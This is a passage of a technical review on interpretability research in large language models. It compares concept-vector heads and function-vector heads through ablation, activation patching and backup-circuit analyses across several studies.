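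Transfer from multiple-choice prompts is less certain than transfer between languages. In the 2025 preprint, antonym concept vectors from French prompts worked about as well as English ones, but vectors from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect. In the later study, multiple-choice vectors had a clear effect in the "salty" example. That study selected heads using seven relations instead of three, and searched for the best number of heads and multiplier. The search used antonym prompts and maximised the average effect across all formats, so results may be better for antonyms than for a new relation.

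### Correct concept, wrong answer

In the 2025 preprint, concept vectors clustered by concept even for the 132 of 300 open-ended prompts that the model answered incorrectly. The preprint interprets the selected heads as feature detectors whose output later layers may or may not use to choose the next token.

However, some of the answers marked incorrect may have been reasonable, because the researchers accepted only the expected word. If the dataset listed "sweet" as the antonym of "salty", for example, "bland" would be marked wrong even though the model had applied the relation. Having people judge the answers would show how often the model failed to apply the concept even though the concept vector was right.

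### Removing heads in 17 models

Pinier and colleagues tested the same distinction by ablation, using their task of completing patterns such as AAABAAA. They ranked every head in 17 models by its concept score, by its estimated patching effect, and by the similarity of its geometry to human EEG recordings. They then removed heads from the top of each ranking down and measured accuracy on 200 multiple-choice items. As a control, they removed the same number of heads in five random orders.

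To save computation, they estimated most patching effects from gradients. The gradient measures how much the correct answer's probability changes when a head's output changes slightly. Multiplying it by the difference between the corrupted and clean outputs approximates the effect of patching. In Llama 3.1 70B, the top 20 heads under this approximation overlapped 95% with the top 20 from actual patching. The complete rankings agreed less well, with a rank correlation of 0.60.

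| Ranking | Largest average accuracy loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching effect (function-vector heads) | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept score (concept-vector heads) | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Similarity to human EEG | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Averaged over the first 30% of heads removed, removing either function-vector heads or concept-vector heads did more damage than removing random heads in all 17 models. Removing the heads that resembled brain activity did so in 15 models. The concept heads therefore appear to contribute to performance, but many heads are involved. In Llama 3.1 70B, 19.5% of the heads is almost 1,000, whereas Opiełka and colleagues built their concept vectors from one to five heads.

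Removals on this scale can also cause general damage. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing the top 125 function-vector heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below 25%, which is chance level for four options, and removing 800 lowered it to zero. An answer counted as correct only if the correct word was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. A model that had lost only the pattern but could still choose one of the options would score about 25%, so a score of zero suggests that the model had also lost the ability to answer in the required form.

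Pinier and colleagues also studied repetition heads, which attend to the repeated symbols in a sequence. These heads tend to have high concept scores and lie in similar layers to the concept heads, so they might supply the concept heads with information about the pattern. To test this in Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers removed the 130 strongest repetition heads and examined the outputs of 73 concept heads in later layers.

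| Heads removed | Change in accuracy | Change in agreement between formats |
|---|---|---|
| 130 repetition heads | −5.5 points | +0.026 |
| 25 random heads (average of five sets) | −3.8 points | −0.017 |
| 130 novelty heads from similar layers | −15 points | −0.060 |

The last column refers to the correlation between a concept head's multiple-choice and open-ended RDMs, which averaged 0.40 before any removal. Novelty heads attend to the symbol that appears only once. After each removal, a classifier trained on the concept heads' original outputs still identified the pattern on every trial.

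Removing repetition heads thus lowered the model's accuracy without degrading the measured concept representation. Accuracy must have fallen for another reason, or because of a change in the concept heads that these measures don't capture. The classifier is also a lenient test, since its accuracy was already 100% and the outputs could have become somewhat less distinct without causing an error.

### Why ablation finds a role that patching misses

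Patching didn't identify Opiełka and colleagues' concept heads as important, but ablating Pinier and colleagues' concept heads lowered accuracy. The two results concern different tasks, and the model may not depend equally on a head that encodes antonyms and a head that encodes the pattern AAABAAA, even if both have high concept scores.

The interventions also cover different parts of the prompt. Pinier and colleagues computed the concept and patching scores from head outputs at the last token, but ablated each head at every token. A concept head might contribute by processing the solved examples earlier in the prompt. Ablating it at every token would disrupt that processing, but patching only its last-token output would not reveal the effect.

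Redundancy can also hide a unit's role. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examined a small network with several induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Removing the strongest head left accuracy at around 98%, because the weaker ones could do the same job together. Keeping only the strongest head in its layer gave about the same accuracy, so ablating just that head would suggest that it does nothing when it can do the task alone. If concept heads duplicate one another like this, accuracy will fall only after the researcher removes many of them.

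The extra damage might also arise because some heads in the concept ranking are function-vector heads. Random sets contain some of these heads too, so the overlap would explain the extra damage only if it were larger than chance predicts, as it is in Opiełka and colleagues' top 100 lists.

Yin and Steinhardt dealt with a similar problem when they compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks with solved examples more than removing random heads did. They then repeated the experiment but kept any induction head that was also among the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy hardly more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still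 reduced accuracy substantially. The same method would show whether concept heads matter apart from their overlap with function-vector heads.

The random controls in the 17-model study matched the number of heads removed but not their layers. The top concept heads in Llama 3.1 70B lie in the middle layers, while the random heads come from the whole model. If heads in the middle layers are generally more important, removing the concept heads will do more damage than removing random ones, even if their concept score is irrelevant.

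The location of the removed novelty heads seems to have mattered more than their number. Removing the 800 heads that best fit the novelty profile, regardless of layer, lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 8 points, while removing 130 novelty heads from layers similar to those of the repetition heads lowered it by 15. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that layer-matched controls would help separate the effect of the selection criterion from that of location.

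### Choosing heads by their effect first

Yang and colleagues worked in the opposite order in their study of ABA and ABB rules. They first used patching to find the attention heads that affect the model's answer, then applied RSA to work out what those heads represent.

Their patching experiment distinguishes a token from its role. Consider two simplified prompts with one solved example each:

- "cat dog cat, sun map" follows the ABA rule, so the next word should be "sun".
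- "dog cat cat, map sun" follows the ABB rule, so the next word should again be "sun".

The correct answer is "sun" in both prompts, but it is the first item of the unfinished triple in the ABA prompt and the second item in the ABB prompt. Suppose we insert a head's output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the head carries the answer, the model should still output "sun". If it carries the role "second item", the model should switch to "map", which is not the correct answer to either prompt. A shift towards "map" is therefore good evidence that the patch transferred an abstract role.

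Yang and colleagues measured this shift in logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If "map" starts 4 points below "sun" and the patch moves it to 1 point above, the head's effect is 5. They used this procedure at the final position to find symbolic induction heads, which predict the role of the next token. To find the heads that retrieve the token itself, they used a different pair of prompts, in which the rule stayed the same but the answer changed.

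The similarity matrices described earlier supported these interpretations, although the heads that carried roles also retained some information about the tokens. The researchers then ablated the heads to test whether the model needed them. As they removed more of the top-ranked heads, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. They measured this on new prompts, so the result doesn't depend on the prompts they used to select the heads.

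For comparison, they removed the heads with the lowest patching scores from the same layers, and had to remove almost every head in the model to produce a similar loss. This comparison accounts for differences between layers, which the 17-model study didn't do. But choosing the lowest-scoring heads makes the contrast as large as possible. Removing random heads from the same layers would give a better estimate of how unusual the selected heads are.

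The symbolic induction heads were nearly the same as the function-vector heads. Across all heads in Llama 3 70B, the scores used to identify the two types had a correlation of 0.82. Some agreement is unsurprising, because both scores measure patching effects at the end of similar prompts. Still, the overlap means that heads chosen for their causal effect can have a fairly abstract geometry.

Yang and colleagues' result is consistent with Opiełka and colleagues' finding that function vectors cluster by format. Yang and colleagues varied the tokens and the rule but kept the prompt format constant, and function vectors do separate concepts within one format. The two results could both be explained by heads that represent a task independently of its particular words but not of its format. Repeating Yang and colleagues' experiment with multiple-choice prompts would test this explanation.

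Starting with RSA can select heads whose information the model doesn't use. Starting with patching instead finds only heads whose individual effect is large enough to detect, so it would miss a concept that many heads carry redundantly or jointly.

### Detection followed by execution

Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations for the division between concept heads and function-vector heads. In one, concept heads identify the relation in the prompt, and function-vector heads use it to produce an answer in the required format. This would explain why concept vectors can be correct when the answer is wrong, since the function-vector heads could still fail. It would also fit the steering results, in which function vectors carry details such as language and brackets.

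The patching results are some evidence against this explanation. If function-vector heads depend on concept heads, restoring a concept head's output in a corrupted prompt should help the function-vector heads recover the task. Single-head patching found no such effect, although it could have missed one if the function-vector heads need input from several concept heads at once. The two kinds of head also lie in similar layers. A head can't affect another in its own layer or an earlier one at the same token, so only concept heads in earlier layers could supply information to a given function-vector head.

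A direct test would remove the concept heads and examine both the outputs of the function-vector heads and the model's answer. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ran a similar test on other heads. The models received token sequences in which a hidden context determined which token followed which. The researchers removed all heads from which they could decode this context with more than 85% accuracy. Predictions were then much worse than when they removed the same number of heads chosen at random from those that encoded the context poorly.

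The induction heads, which the researchers had left in place, also became less accurate at attending to the right earlier tokens. In this case, heads chosen for the information they encode appeared to guide other heads that help produce the answer. An equivalent result in Opiełka and colleagues' models would be that removing the concept heads makes function vectors for different relations harder to tell apart.

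### A backup circuit

The other explanation is that concept heads are a backup that normally has little effect on the answer but can partly take over when the main heads fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) describes a well-studied example in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model's logit for "Mary" is 2.57 higher than its logit for "John". Three attention heads, called name movers, help write "Mary" to the output. Removing all three changes the margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together does 1.9 times the total damage of removing each group separately.

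A backup of this kind can look exactly like an irrelevant head while the main heads are working. Gong and colleagues prove that scores based only on a head's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model can't always distinguish the two. They therefore compute

growth = effect of removing the head after removing the main heads − effect of removing it from the intact model

Growth is about zero for an irrelevant head or one that is equally important in both conditions, and positive for a backup. Ranking heads by growth distinguished the eight known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score from the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the result depended on which heads they removed.

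To apply this test to concept heads, a researcher would measure the effect of removing them before and after removing the function-vector heads. For example, suppose removing the concept heads lowers the correct answer's logit by 0.1 in the intact model but by 1.5 after the function-vector heads are removed. This would support the backup explanation, provided the effect did not grow as much when other heads with a similar effect on performance were removed instead of the function-vector heads. The logit is a better measure here than accuracy, which may be too low after the first removal to fall much further.

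The 17-model study suggests that concept heads could be at most a partial backup on the pattern task, because removing function-vector heads caused large losses even though most concept heads should still have been in place. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the backups made up for most of the loss. But Pinier and colleagues removed many more heads, and a backup might compensate better when only three or five are removed.

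Even positive growth wouldn't prove that the concept heads had been inactive before. Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent backups are often components that were working against the main one all along. Removing the main component also removes the signal that caused this opposition, so the later component seems to start helping. They studied judgements of true and false statements in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first identified one or two neurons per model that had a large effect on the answer, then weakened these neurons' signal in steps and measured the contribution E of later components. Within the normal range of the signal, it followed a straight line:

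E = own + γλ

Here λ is the dose from the earlier example, "own" is the component's contribution when the signal is absent, and γ is a fixed slope. If own is 0.5 and γ is −1, the component's effect on the correct answer's margin changes steadily, with no threshold, from +0.5 when the signal is absent to 0 at half signal and −0.5 at full signal. Of the 81 later components tested, 52 had a reliably negative slope and 16 a reliably positive one.

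Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth, so these proportions don't apply to components in general. They also tested only true-or-false judgements and the GPT-2 small example, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law. Their method could still help to interpret any growth in the effect of concept heads. A researcher could weaken the function-vector heads' signal in small steps. If the concept heads are a true backup, they should have little effect at first and a larger one after the signal falls below some level. If their contribution instead changes by the same amount at every step, they were already connected to the function-vector heads in the intact model.
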